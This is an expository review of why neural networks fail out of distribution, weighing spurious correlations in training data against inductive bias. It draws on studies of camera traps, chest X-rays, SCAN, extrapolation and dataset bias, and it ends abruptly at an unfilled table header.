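# Why neural networks fail out of distribution: inductive bias and spurious correlations

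## Out-of-distribution failure and its two explanations

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets those numbers so that the function's outputs match the labels on a collection of examples, such as "coyote" for a photograph or "pneumonia" for an X-ray. Developers then usually test the network on examples they held back from the same collection. A network can score almost perfectly on that test and still do badly on data from another place, time or camera. Researchers call this out-of-distribution failure.

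In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured out-of-distribution failure in a classifier trained to tell apart 15 kinds of animal. Both the training and test pictures came from camera traps in the American Southwest. These cameras are triggered by motion or heat, and biologists leave them in one spot to monitor animals. The classifier's error rate was 19.06 per cent on new pictures from the training locations and 41.04 per cent on pictures from nine other locations. The overall mix of species was similar in both cases, so a change in the animals probably does not account for the difference.

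One explanation for out-of-distribution failure concerns the training data, which contain features that correlate with the label only because of how the examples were collected. A network that relies on such a feature fails when the correlation no longer holds. The other explanation concerns the learner. Many different rules fit the same examples, and something in the network's design or training leads it to learn one that fails on data from a different distribution. Both explanations have good evidence behind them, and they are harder to separate than they seem.

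### Distributions, risk and shift

Here, a distribution is a source of random pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is its label. The training examples come from the training distribution. New data from the same distribution are in-distribution (ID), and data from a different one are out-of-distribution (OOD). A test set held out from the original dataset therefore measures only ID performance.

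To compare rules one needs a loss, ℓ(f(x), y), which puts a number on how wrong the prediction f(x) is when the true label is y. The risk of a rule f under a distribution P is its expected loss there:

R(f; P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

Nobody can compute this exactly, because nobody has the whole distribution. Ordinary training therefore uses empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average loss on the n available examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). If the examples come from several hospitals or countries, ERM pools them and ignores where each one came from.

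For performance elsewhere, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use the worst case over a set of distributions 𝓕:

OOD risk of f = max R(f; P), over all P in 𝓕.

Whether a network counts as robust depends on which distributions 𝓕 includes. Arjovsky and colleagues allow even environments in which someone has switched off the Sun. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) points out that no rule can do well on every conceivable distribution (the no-free-lunch argument), so choosing 𝓕 means making an assumption about which conditions the network might meet.

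The two most important kinds of change are covariate shift and concept shift. Under covariate shift, the input distribution P(x) differs between training and test, but the relation of input to label, P(y | x), stays the same. Under concept shift, P(y | x) itself changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives an example of concept shift in which the same article counts as local or world news depending on where the newspaper is. The two shifts can occur together, and they are hard to distinguish for inputs that never occur in the training distribution. A network trained only on photographs has no training-time P(y | x) for pencil sketches, so there is nothing to compare the test-time relation with. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined in this situation and proposes a replacement.

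### Core features, spurious features and inductive bias

A core feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in every distribution of interest. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not in all of those distributions. A learned rule that relies on a spurious feature is called a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) organised a research programme around this term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*.

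There are two common ways to define core and spurious features formally. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) splits the input into a core part and a spurious part, x = (xᶜ, xˢ). Between training and test, P(xᶜ | y) stays the same while P(xˢ | y) changes. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) instead considers the classifier with the smallest worst-case error over a set of distributions. It calls the features this classifier uses invariant, its term for core, and the rest spurious. Under both definitions, whether a feature is spurious depends on which distributions are compared as well as on the feature itself, so a core feature may become spurious when another distribution is added.

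Outside such formal definitions, the word "spurious" varies in meaning. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, produced by coincidence or by a third variable that drives both quantities. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and found that only 12 used the word in this causal sense. In 126 papers a correlation was spurious because it failed to hold on other data, in 104 because it was irrelevant to the task, in 80 because relying on it did harm, and in 53 because a human would not have used it. Many papers combined several of these meanings.

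A correlation can be spurious in one sense but not in another. The Moon drives both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the correlation between tide and brightness is non-causal, but it is stable, and a model that predicted one from the other would work reasonably well. Online abuse does disproportionately mention minority groups, so a filter that learns this has learned something true and fairly stable, but it will also delete harmless posts by and about those groups. For out-of-distribution failure, the relevant sense of "spurious" is that the correlation does not hold on other data. A feature can be non-causal, distasteful or alien to human perception and still predict well in a new setting.

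Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another that fits the training data equally well. It covers the architecture (how the network's units connect), the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the loss and the format of the input. Geirhos and colleagues also include the training data. Their definition is defensible, but it makes blaming the data one way of blaming the bias, so the dispute between the two explanations can only be stated using the narrower definition.

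### A thousand cows and camels

The standard illustration is a classifier that mistakes cows for camels. It began with Beery and colleagues, who showed three photographs of cows and the labels that a commercial service, Clarifai, gave them. The service labeled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For two pictures of cows by the sea, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow". Arjovsky and colleagues added the camels a year later, in what they call a thought experiment, but some later papers cite Beery and colleagues for the whole example.

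The thought experiment is still useful, and numbers make it clearer. Suppose we have 1,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels. In 900 of them, the animal has its usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels. In the other 100, also half cows and half camels, the backgrounds are swapped. Suppose also that shape always identifies the animal.

A rule that classifies by shape gets all 1,000 images right. A rule that classifies by background (grass means cow, sand means camel) gets 900 right, or 90 per cent. On a test set where every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass, the shape rule still scores 100 per cent, but the background rule scores zero, well below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

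A third rule classifies by background but also stores each of the 100 exceptional photographs with its correct label.

| Rule | The 1,000 training photographs | New photographs, same mix | Every background reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Background | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Background, exceptions memorised | 100% | 90% | 0% |

A developer needs new ID photographs to tell the memorising rule from the shape rule, because both have the same training accuracy. Even this test works only because a tenth of the photographs are reversed. If the collection had contained no reversed photographs, all three rules would have scored 100 per cent on every test drawn from it.

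Classifiers also memorise exceptions in simulation. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) trained a linear classifier on artificial data with one core feature, one spurious feature and 1,200 features of pure noise. The core feature alone could separate the classes almost perfectly. The spurious feature had a correlation of only 0.8 with the label, but its scale was four times larger, which made it faster to learn. The classifier trained with ERM used the spurious feature for most examples and the noise to memorise the rest.

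The example also shows how much OOD risk depends on the choice of 𝓕. Let q be the share of photographs with the usual background, and count each mistake as a loss of 1. The background rule's risk is then 1 − q. If 𝓕 includes distributions with every q from 0 to 1, the rule's OOD risk is 1, meaning that it gets every photograph wrong in the worst case. If q ranges only from 0.8 to 0.9, the rule's OOD risk is 0.2, meaning that it gets 20% wrong in the worst case. The shape rule's risk is zero for every q.

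Reversing the backgrounds is covariate shift if the input is the whole photograph, because a picture of a cow on sand shows a cow in both sets and only the frequency of such pictures changes. If the input is the background alone, it is concept shift, because the probability of "cow" given grass drops from 0.9 to 0. A network that uses only the background therefore faces concept shift, even though the relationship between whole photographs and their labels has not changed.

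### Why both explanations sound right

Suppose the developer discards 800 of the 900 ordinary photographs, leaving 100 ordinary and 100 reversed. Background now predicts the label no better than chance, so a learner gains nothing by using it. The failure disappears, which suggests that the data were at fault. Idrissi and colleagues did the equivalent in their simulation, and the classifier switched to the core feature.

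Suppose instead that the developer keeps all 1,000 photographs and switches to a learner with a strong bias toward shape. Shape fits every example, so the learner doesn't rely on background. The failure disappears again, but this time the original learner appears to have been the cause. Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example in which they trained a small fully connected network to tell stars from moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image, and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by position, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the shape. According to them, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, would be unable to use this shortcut even if trained on the same images.

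Neither argument refutes the other, because the failure needs both ingredients: a background that predicts the label and a learner that uses it.

Balancing helps less on real data than in the toy example. Idrissi and colleagues also balanced four standard benchmarks by discarding examples from the larger groups. Each group is one combination of label and spurious feature, such as land birds over water. They scored each model by its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group it handles worst. Balancing raised the average score across the benchmarks from 73.5 per cent under plain ERM to 78.8 per cent. The gain was about ten points on comments from online forums but barely one on a sentence-comparison task. One possible reason so much failure remained is that balancing does not always do what its users intend. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing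 Data for Fairness or Robustness*, show that in many cases a balanced dataset does not correspond to one with only the unwanted dependency removed.

It is therefore more useful to ask how much OOD accuracy changes when only the data or only the learner changes, and whether the failure requires a spurious feature at all, than to ask which of the two is the cause. Three tests help answer these questions.

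### Fix the data, vary the learner

If two learners see the same examples but fail to different degrees, the difference comes from the learners. Barsbey and colleagues varied little besides the learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the parameters. In one of their datasets, each image shows two handwritten digits side by side. One digit determines the label, and the other agrees with the label in 97.5 per cent of training images. Networks trained with higher learning rates relied more on the digit that determines the label, and they scored higher when the other digit no longer helped predict it.

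In a purer version of this test, the competing features are equally predictive. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) borrows the design from cognitive psychology. Colour and shape both predict the category perfectly in training, and the test item has the colour of one category and the shape of the other, so the training data don't determine which category the learner picks. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) ran this kind of test with colour, shape, size and orientation on three quite different architectures. All three relied mainly on colour, two of them almost exclusively.

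That result also shows that when every learner behaves alike, the test cannot distinguish a bias they all share from a property of the features.

### Fix the learner, vary the data

Nagarajan and colleagues took images of handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, and added an artificial "background" with two possible values. Across training sets, the background agreed with the label anywhere from half the time (no correlation) to always. In the test set it always disagreed. They trained a max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points, and its test accuracy fell progressively as the training correlation rose. The learner was the same throughout, so the change in the data caused the fall. The experiment doesn't measure how steep the fall would be for another learner, which is why both this test and the previous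 one are needed.

### Remove the correlation

Both of those tests assume there is a spurious feature. Another test is to remove it. If a network still fails when nothing spurious predicts the label, then shortcuts explain only part of the failure, and no amount of balancing would have fixed the rest.

Beery and colleagues' camera-trap study provides a rough version of this test. They trained a second classifier on pictures cropped to a box around the animal, which removes most of the scenery. Error at new locations dropped from 41.04 to 19.56 per cent, so scenery had mattered a great deal. But error at familiar locations also dropped, from 19.06 to 8.14 per cent, so the error rate at new locations was still more than twice as high. The remaining gap may still involve shortcuts, because the crops keep the lighting, the camera's angle and a margin of background, and any of these might correlate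 with particular species at particular sites. A decisive test needs data in which the experimenter controls every feature.

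## Extrapolation requires assumptions (from 1980)

A learner can fail on controlled data much simpler than photographs, even when the data contain no spurious feature. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell explained why in a 1980 technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Suppose a learner starts with every possible yes-or-no rule and discards those that contradict its examples. For any input outside the examples, half of the remaining rules answer yes and half answer no. A learner with no preference among these rules can only repeat the labels it has seen. To classify anything new, it must prefer some rules to others. This preference is called an inductive bias, which Mitchell called simply a bias.

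Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the point with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, so there are eight kinds of bowl and 2⁸ = 256 ways to divide them into tasty and not tasty. A taster who has tried six kinds can rule out all but four of the 256, one for each possible pair of answers for the two untried kinds. Whatever the taster predicts for those two, both predictions are right in one of the four cases, exactly one is right in two cases, and neither is right in the remaining case. The average error across the four cases is therefore one half.

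### No free lunch

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that this kind of count comes out the same for every learning algorithm. For problems with two classes, the theorem says that

average of L(A(S)) = 1/2.

Here S is the training sample, A(S) is the classifier that algorithm A produces from it, and L is that classifier's error rate on inputs outside S. The average is over samples and over every possible relation between inputs and labels, all weighted equally. It is the same for every A, so no algorithm beats any other on average. Cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the model that does best on held-out parts of the training data, does no better on average than choosing the model that does worst on them.

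The obvious objection to the theorem is that it treats every relation between inputs and labels as equally likely. Under that assumption, the label of each unseen input is a coin flip, regardless of the training examples. Rao and colleagues made this objection to an earlier version of the theorem in 1995. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote their description of such a world as "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Unsurprisingly, all algorithms are equally good there. Wolpert replied that the user of an algorithm has the burden of proving that it suits the real world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that equal weighting is also an assumption, and that Wolpert never justified it.

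They keep a weaker claim that needs no weighting: for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. This is enough to support Mitchell's conclusion. It doesn't imply that all algorithms are equally good, and one bias may still suit the actual world better than another.

There is good evidence that the real world is far from uniformly random. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Random data almost never compress, since at most one bit string in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself. Real datasets and their labels compress a great deal. Goldblum and colleagues also reshaped tables of airline delays and advertising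 clicks into images and gave them to convolutional networks designed for photographs. The networks still generalised to new rows of the tables, apparently because their bias toward simple functions suits many kinds of data.

That answers the objection to machine learning based on the no-free-lunch theorem, but it doesn't explain out-of-distribution failure. A preference for simplicity can lead to accurate predictions on new data from the same source, yet two simple rules can both fit that data and disagree on data from other sources.

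### Two functions that agree where the data are

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, make this problem precise. Suppose all the training inputs fall in some range W, the training window, and that one of two functions, P₁ or P₂, produced the labels. The functions nearly agree on the window. More exactly, if x comes from the training distribution, then

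√E[(P₁(x) − P₂(x))²] ≤ ε_W,

so ε_W is a cap on the typical gap between them. There are n training examples, and each label is the true function's value plus random noise from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A test T is any procedure that looks at the n examples and answers 1 or 2. Proposition 1 of the paper says that for every test,

min over k of Pr[T answers k when P_k is the true function] ≤ Φ(t_W / 2), where t_W = √n · ε_W / σ.

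The left side is the lower of the test's success rates in the two cases. On the right, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so Φ(0) is one half. t_W measures the gap between the functions relative to the noise that remains after n examples.

To prove the bound, fix the inputs and treat the n labels as a point in n-dimensional space. Each function gives a distribution over such points, and the two distributions have the same spread but different centres. The best possible test is to choose the function whose centre is nearer to the observed point, and it succeeds with probability Φ(S / 2σ), where S is the distance between the centres. The bound follows because S² is at most n·ε_W² on average.

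With a noise level of 0.5, a gap of 0.071 and 200 examples, t_W is about 2 and no test can guarantee a success rate above 84 per cent. With 20 examples the ceiling drops to about 62 per cent, not much better than chance. With 2,000 it rises above 99.9 per cent, which is effectively no limit. The proposition is therefore informative only when the gap is small relative to the noise for the given sample size (ε_W√n much smaller than σ). Then it applies to training loss, held-out loss and cross-validation, since all of them are calculated from data in the window.

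The no-free-lunch theorem assumes that any function could be the true one, whereas this result requires only two well-behaved functions. Assuming that the true function is smooth or simple avoids the no-free-lunch problem, but it doesn't help choose between two functions that are both smooth and simple. Data from just outside the window can help, because the functions begin to differ there.

### A sine wave and its imitation

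The paper's main example is the function sin x for x between −π and π. A polynomial with five terms imitates it closely there:

x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!

The degree-9 Taylor polynomial of sin x around 0 gives about 0.007 at x = π and about 796 at x = 3π. The true value is 0 at both points.

Aguilar and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers on noiseless values of sin x from the window and tested it between π and 3π. They then trained an identical network with sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x. They also gave both kinds of input to TabPFN, which is pretrained to make predictions from tables, and TimesFM, which is pretrained to forecast time series, without changing either model's parameters.

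| Model | Input | Error inside the window | Error from π to 3π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| Network | sin x, cos x | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | x | 0.2% | 226.2% |
| TabPFN | sin x, cos x | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | the series alone | not reported | 8.9% |
| TimesFM | the series with sin x, cos x | not reported | 1.0% |

The error is the average mistake divided by the average size of the true value, so a model that always output zero would have an error of 100 per cent. The network's error on raw inputs was higher than that. Its error inside the window did not indicate this failure, a problem researchers call underspecification when they find it in deployed models.

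Sine and cosine work as inputs because they repeat. Every x between π and 3π has the same sine and cosine as some x inside the window, so none of the network's inputs are unfamiliar. The example is also fairly easy, since one of the two inputs is the answer. Proposition 1 does not apply to it, because without noise the examples contain enough information to tell the sine from the polynomial. The network still failed without these inputs because nothing in ordinary training favours a periodic continuation. Cross-validation did only somewhat better. When Aguilar and colleagues used it to choose among four sets of input features for the sine, it picked the right one 81.3 per cent of the time. Scoring the candidates on a thin strip of data just outside the window picked the right one every time.

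TimesFM did fairly well on the sine wave without any help, presumably because its pretraining had included many periodic series. But it also continued examples from the polynomial as a sine wave. The assumption of periodicity was wrong there, and the model's error was 99.8 per cent.

### Correct features are not enough

Aguilar and colleagues tested a less contrived case, using real planets. Kepler's third law relates a planet's orbital period to its distance from its star and the star's mass, and the relation is linear in the logarithms of all three. They fitted models to 1,881 planets that orbit close to their stars and tested them on 481 that orbit farther out. Linear regression on the logarithms had an OOD error of 3.8 per cent, compared with 79.0 per cent for a neural network on the raw quantities and 60.9 per cent for a neural network on the logarithms. The second network had the right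 features and fitted the nearby planets almost as well as the regression did, but it was not constrained to be linear, and its predictions departed from the linear relation beyond the training data.

Even with the right features, a model must extrapolate from them correctly and have enough data to cover the range of feature values. In an artificial periodic task, Aguilar and colleagues found that the number of examples required grew roughly as 4ᵈ, where d is the number of dimensions. For six dimensions, 4ᵈ is 4,096. They also found that incomplete features can be worse than none. When they supplied sine and cosine for only some of four interacting coordinates, the OOD error was between 0.503 and 0.599, compared with 0.353 for raw inputs.

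Aguilar and colleagues conclude that correct features are necessary but not sufficient. The claim that they are necessary is weaker than it sounds, because the paper treats the features and the model as one combined assumption. If a network extrapolates well from raw inputs, they can say that the architecture or the pretraining supplied what the features did not. This leaves only Mitchell's point that the assumption has to come from somewhere.

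The assumption can be simple. A network trained to detect tumours in microscope images of lymph nodes ranked a tumour image above a normal one 99.8 per cent of the time on images from hospitals it was trained on, but 75.4 per cent of the time on images from a new hospital. Correcting every image for differences in chemical staining raised the score at the new hospital to 98.4 per cent. Just standardising each image's colour channels worked equally well.

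### How networks extrapolate by default

If a developer supplies no special features, the network's design still determines how it extrapolates. Many networks consist of ReLU units, each of which outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. In a network with one layer of these units, each unit's z changes at a constant rate as the input moves outward from the origin in a straight line, so it crosses zero at most once. Beyond the last crossing, every unit either stays off or grows at a constant rate, so the network's output changes linearly.

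Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, show how soon this happens. Let v be a direction, t the distance travelled along it and h a further step. They prove that

f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β_v · h as t grows,

where the slope β_v depends on the direction and the training data, and the difference from a constant slope shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof assumes an idealised network, infinitely wide and trained in infinitesimally small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, predictions became almost perfectly straight as soon as they left the training range.

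A ReLU network therefore cannot follow a parabola or a sine wave much beyond its training data, even if it fits the curve well within that range. Whether it can follow a linear function depends on the training data. Xu and colleagues prove that an idealised network converges to the correct linear function everywhere if the training inputs extend in every direction from the origin. When they held one input feature constant in training, or restricted it to positive values, the networks extrapolated badly even though the target was linear.

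They connect this condition to spurious correlations. If camels appear only in deserts in the training data, some combinations of features are missing, so the condition fails and the network may extrapolate wrongly in the missing directions. The network still extrapolates in a straight line because of its architecture, but whether the slope is right depends on the data.

How a network extrapolates depends on its activation function. Xu and colleagues found that networks of tanh units, which level off for large inputs, extrapolate well when the target is itself a tanh function and poorly otherwise. They also explained why some networks that operate on graphs can handle graphs larger than any they were trained on. Finding a shortest path, for example, involves additions and taking a minimum. If the designer builds the minimum into the architecture, the network only has to learn a linear function,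 which ReLU networks can extrapolate.

A different default appears with images and text. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on inputs increasingly unlike the training data, such as noisier photographs or sketches of familiar objects. Across eight datasets, the predictions drifted towards a constant. The constant was close to the best answer a model could give without seeing the input at all:

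c* = the c that minimises (1/n) Σ ℓ(c, yᵢ).

For an ordinary classifier, c* is the share of each class in the training data. A network trained on equal numbers of cows and camels would drift towards predicting 50 per cent for each.

Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the later layers. After training, these layers respond to a small set of directions in the network's internal features. Familiar inputs produce features that lie mostly along these directions, but the features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside them, so less of the signal gets through at each layer. The output then depends mainly on the constants that each layer adds, which produce a value close to c*.

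The finding that outputs keep rising in a straight line is compatible with the finding that they drift towards a constant, because the two describe different departures from the training data. Xu and colleagues found the straight line by making the inputs larger and larger. The drift towards a constant concerns inputs such as noisy photographs or sketches, which have pixel values in the usual range but unfamiliar patterns.

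The drift makes some failures less dangerous, because the network becomes less confident as it becomes less accurate. Developers can also choose what the network's predictions drift towards. In one of Kang and colleagues' experiments, a network predicted the reward for each action. Naming the right class out of ten earned 1, naming a wrong one earned −4, and abstaining earned 0. The best constant prediction is −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining, so as the images got noisier and the predictions drifted towards these values, the network abstained more often. A standard classifier almost never abstained.

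The drift has exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to make the network err, and Kang and colleagues don't claim to know in general when it will occur. It probably offers little protection against shortcuts. A photo of a cow on a beach contains sand, which is familiar from training, so there is no reason for the signal from the sand to fade.

### New combinations of familiar words

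An input can also be new because it combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built a set of commands called SCAN to test how networks handle such inputs. Its 20,910 commands use 13 words, and each translates into a sequence of actions drawn from six possible ones. "Jump thrice" becomes three jumps, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, done four times. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, and tested them on commands they had not seen.

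When Lake and Baroni trained networks on a random 80 per cent of the commands, the best one got 99.8 per cent of the rest right. Training on only 4 per cent of the commands still gave about 93 per cent accuracy. They then trained on every command that takes up to 22 actions and tested on those that take 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8 per cent right, mostly on the shortest of the test sequences. When they gave the network the correct length of each answer, its accuracy rose to 60.2 per cent, so stopping at the wrong point explained only some of the errors.

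In another test, the training data included "jump" only as a command by itself, but included full sets of commands for the other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run around left". The networks were then tested on commands like "jump twice". A person who knows what "twice" means can do this easily, but Lake and Baroni write that the networks "fail spectacularly".

Those examples fit a rule that treats "jump" like any other verb and a rule that treats it as a special word that always stands alone equally well. People prefer the first rule, but the networks did not. This is the same problem as in the oatmeal example.

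Researchers first looked for a better architecture. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) reports that well-tuned networks with attention, which lets a network focus on particular input words, generalise to some degree on SCAN, and that simpler networks do better. Dessì and Baroni tried convolutional networks in 2019. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), these beat recurrent networks, but their errors followed no pattern, which suggests they had not fully learned any of the rules.

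### Learning the bias from other tasks

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, changed the training of a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, without changing its architecture. They trained it on a long series of small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar, a few worked examples and some new instructions to carry out. Memorising meanings was useless because they kept changing, but a way of working out meanings from examples and combining them carried over from one task to the next.

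Lake and Baroni compared their network with 25 people, who studied 14 examples in an invented language and then responded to 10 new instructions. The people answered correctly 80.7 per cent of the time and the network 82.4 per cent. On answers longer than any in the examples, the people scored 72.5 per cent and the network 77.8 per cent. The scores are close partly because Lake and Baroni had mixed typical human mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people make them. The most systematic of their trained networks made no mistakes when it gave its single best answer each time.

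The method also brought the error on SCAN's "jump" test below 1 per cent. For this test, Lake and Baroni created the many tasks by swapping the meanings of words of the same type, so that "jump" might mean walking in one task and running in another. This teaches the network that verbs are interchangeable, an assumption the original networks lacked. People still chose the assumption, but they put it into the training data rather than the architecture. The benchmark result covers new words and new combinations of words, but not new sentence structures.

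Current architectures can still fail on sequence lengths and positions outside the training range. In Aguilar and colleagues' 2026 study, networks had to label each position in a sequence according to a pattern that repeated every 64, 256 or 512 steps. The study tested a transformer and two newer designs, Mamba and S4D, which carry information forward step by step. With the position encoding of the original transformer, all three were nearly perfect within the training range but wrong at least 97.9 per cent of the time beyond it, about as bad as guessing. When the encoding repeated with the same period as the pattern, their error rates beyond the range were at most 0.2 per cent. Some networks could have learned the right period, but training did not reliably find it. The encoding mattered far more than the choice of architecture, though the task is artificial and the developer has to know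 the period in advance.

Large language models seem to acquire some of this ability without anyone designing tasks for the purpose. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks* reports that models trained on large collections of text can combine new concepts from examples in their input, whereas standard training on the task itself fails. The reason is less clear, but one suggestion is that predicting the next word across enough varied text amounts to practice on many small tasks.

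These results blur the contrast between bias and data, because the many grammars in Lake and Baroni's experiment are training data, but what the network learns from them acts as an inductive bias when it is given a new grammar. The idea that a learner could acquire its bias is nearly as old as Mitchell's argument. *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (Utgoff and Mitchell, 1982) proposed that a program should extend its language for describing concepts when that language cannot express a concept it has to learn. A learner that acquires its bias still needs some bias to generalize correctly from its earlier tasks, and what it learns from them helps only if the next task resembles them.

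## Failures traced to the training data (from 2011)

Work tracing failures to the training data began with photographs, at a time when most image classifiers were not neural networks but simple classifiers applied to hand-designed features, such as the directions of edges. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a classifier of this kind to identify which of 12 well-known research datasets a photograph came from. After training on 1,000 photographs from each dataset, it got 39 per cent of new ones right, compared with 8 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy was still rising at the largest training size tested.

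Torralba and Efros used a classifier to identify which dataset a picture came from. Its success was only partly because some datasets had more city streets or professional photographs than others. When the pictures, from five datasets, were cropped to show only cars, the classifier still identified the right dataset 61 per cent of the time (guessing would give 20 per cent). The cars in one dataset mostly faced sideways, and another had a lot of racing cars.

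These differences hurt the performance of classifiers with ordinary tasks. Torralba and Efros trained car classifiers on six datasets and scored them by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures with cars above pictures without them. The average score was 53.4 per cent when the training and test pictures came from the same dataset and 27.5 per cent when they came from different ones. Two of the classifiers trained to recognise people, however, scored higher on other datasets than on their own, apparently because some of the other datasets were very easy.

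"Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" (2011) suggests several causes of bias in image datasets. Collectors favour certain scenes, and photographers favour certain views (nearly every mug in an image search had its handle on the right). Labellers disagree about what to call things. Datasets also contain too few pictures without the object being classified. If a dataset has boats but no empty lakes, a classifier can use water to identify boats.

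Torralba and Efros also considered whether the algorithms were to blame, since people grow up in a narrow range of surroundings and still recognise things elsewhere. But they argued that if a dataset defines a car as the rear view of a racing car, no reasonable algorithm will apply the label to a family sedan seen from the side.

### The same game with neural networks

Neural networks soon replaced hand-designed features. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) reports that features from a trained convolutional network gave high accuracy within each dataset, but accuracy still fell almost as much as before when a classifier trained on one dataset was tested on another.

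By 2024, researchers had much larger and more varied datasets, some with over a billion images from across the web. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the 2011 game with three of these datasets. A modern convolutional network correctly identified the source dataset for 84.7 per cent of new images, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4 per cent.

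The result hardly depended on which network was used. Five architectures from different periods scored between 77.8 and 84.7 per cent, and a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4 per cent. Liu and He also showed that the network had not just memorised images. Its accuracy on new images rose with more training data, and fell to chance when it had to tell apart three random parts of a single dataset. Traces of file compression were not the main clue either, since the network still scored 68.4 per cent after they shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels.

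These experiments show that datasets contain recognisable signatures, but not that a network trained to recognise cars would use them. Training encourages a network to use a signature only if the signature helps predict the label, as it often does in medical data.

### Cameras and hospitals

Camera traps take pictures automatically, so a photographer's habits don't affect each shot. Beery and colleagues still found that error roughly doubled at new locations, and more pictures from the old locations would not have helped much. In tests on pictures cropped to the animal, accuracy at new locations was 80.6 per cent with a quarter of the training pictures, 83.0 per cent with half and 83.4 per cent with all of them.

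They estimated that a species needs about 500 training pictures to reach a certain error rate at familiar locations and about 10,000 to reach it at new ones. The estimate is rough, because individual species varied widely around the trend. At new locations, error rose by about 30 per cent for finding an animal in the picture and 115 per cent for naming it. New locations remain a central challenge in the field, according to *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a camera-trap benchmark for animals that damage crops in Japan.

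Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images but about 1 per cent of those from the other two sources, so an X-ray's source was a strong predictor of the diagnosis.

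A network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify where an X-ray came from was correct for 99.95 per cent of the NIH images and 99.98 per cent of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the picture to show left and right. But removing the markers would not have solved the problem, because most regions of a typical NIH image were enough on their own to identify the source with high confidence. Another network identified which department at Mount Sinai had taken a portable X-ray, with no errors on 6,254 test images. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and their patients had different rates of pneumonia.

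Zech and colleagues measured pneumonia detection by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH data had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two combined, but 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Even the 0.931 was misleading, since the AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, gave 0.861 on the combined data.

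To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, they built five training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two sources. Each set had 20,000 patients, half from each source, and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
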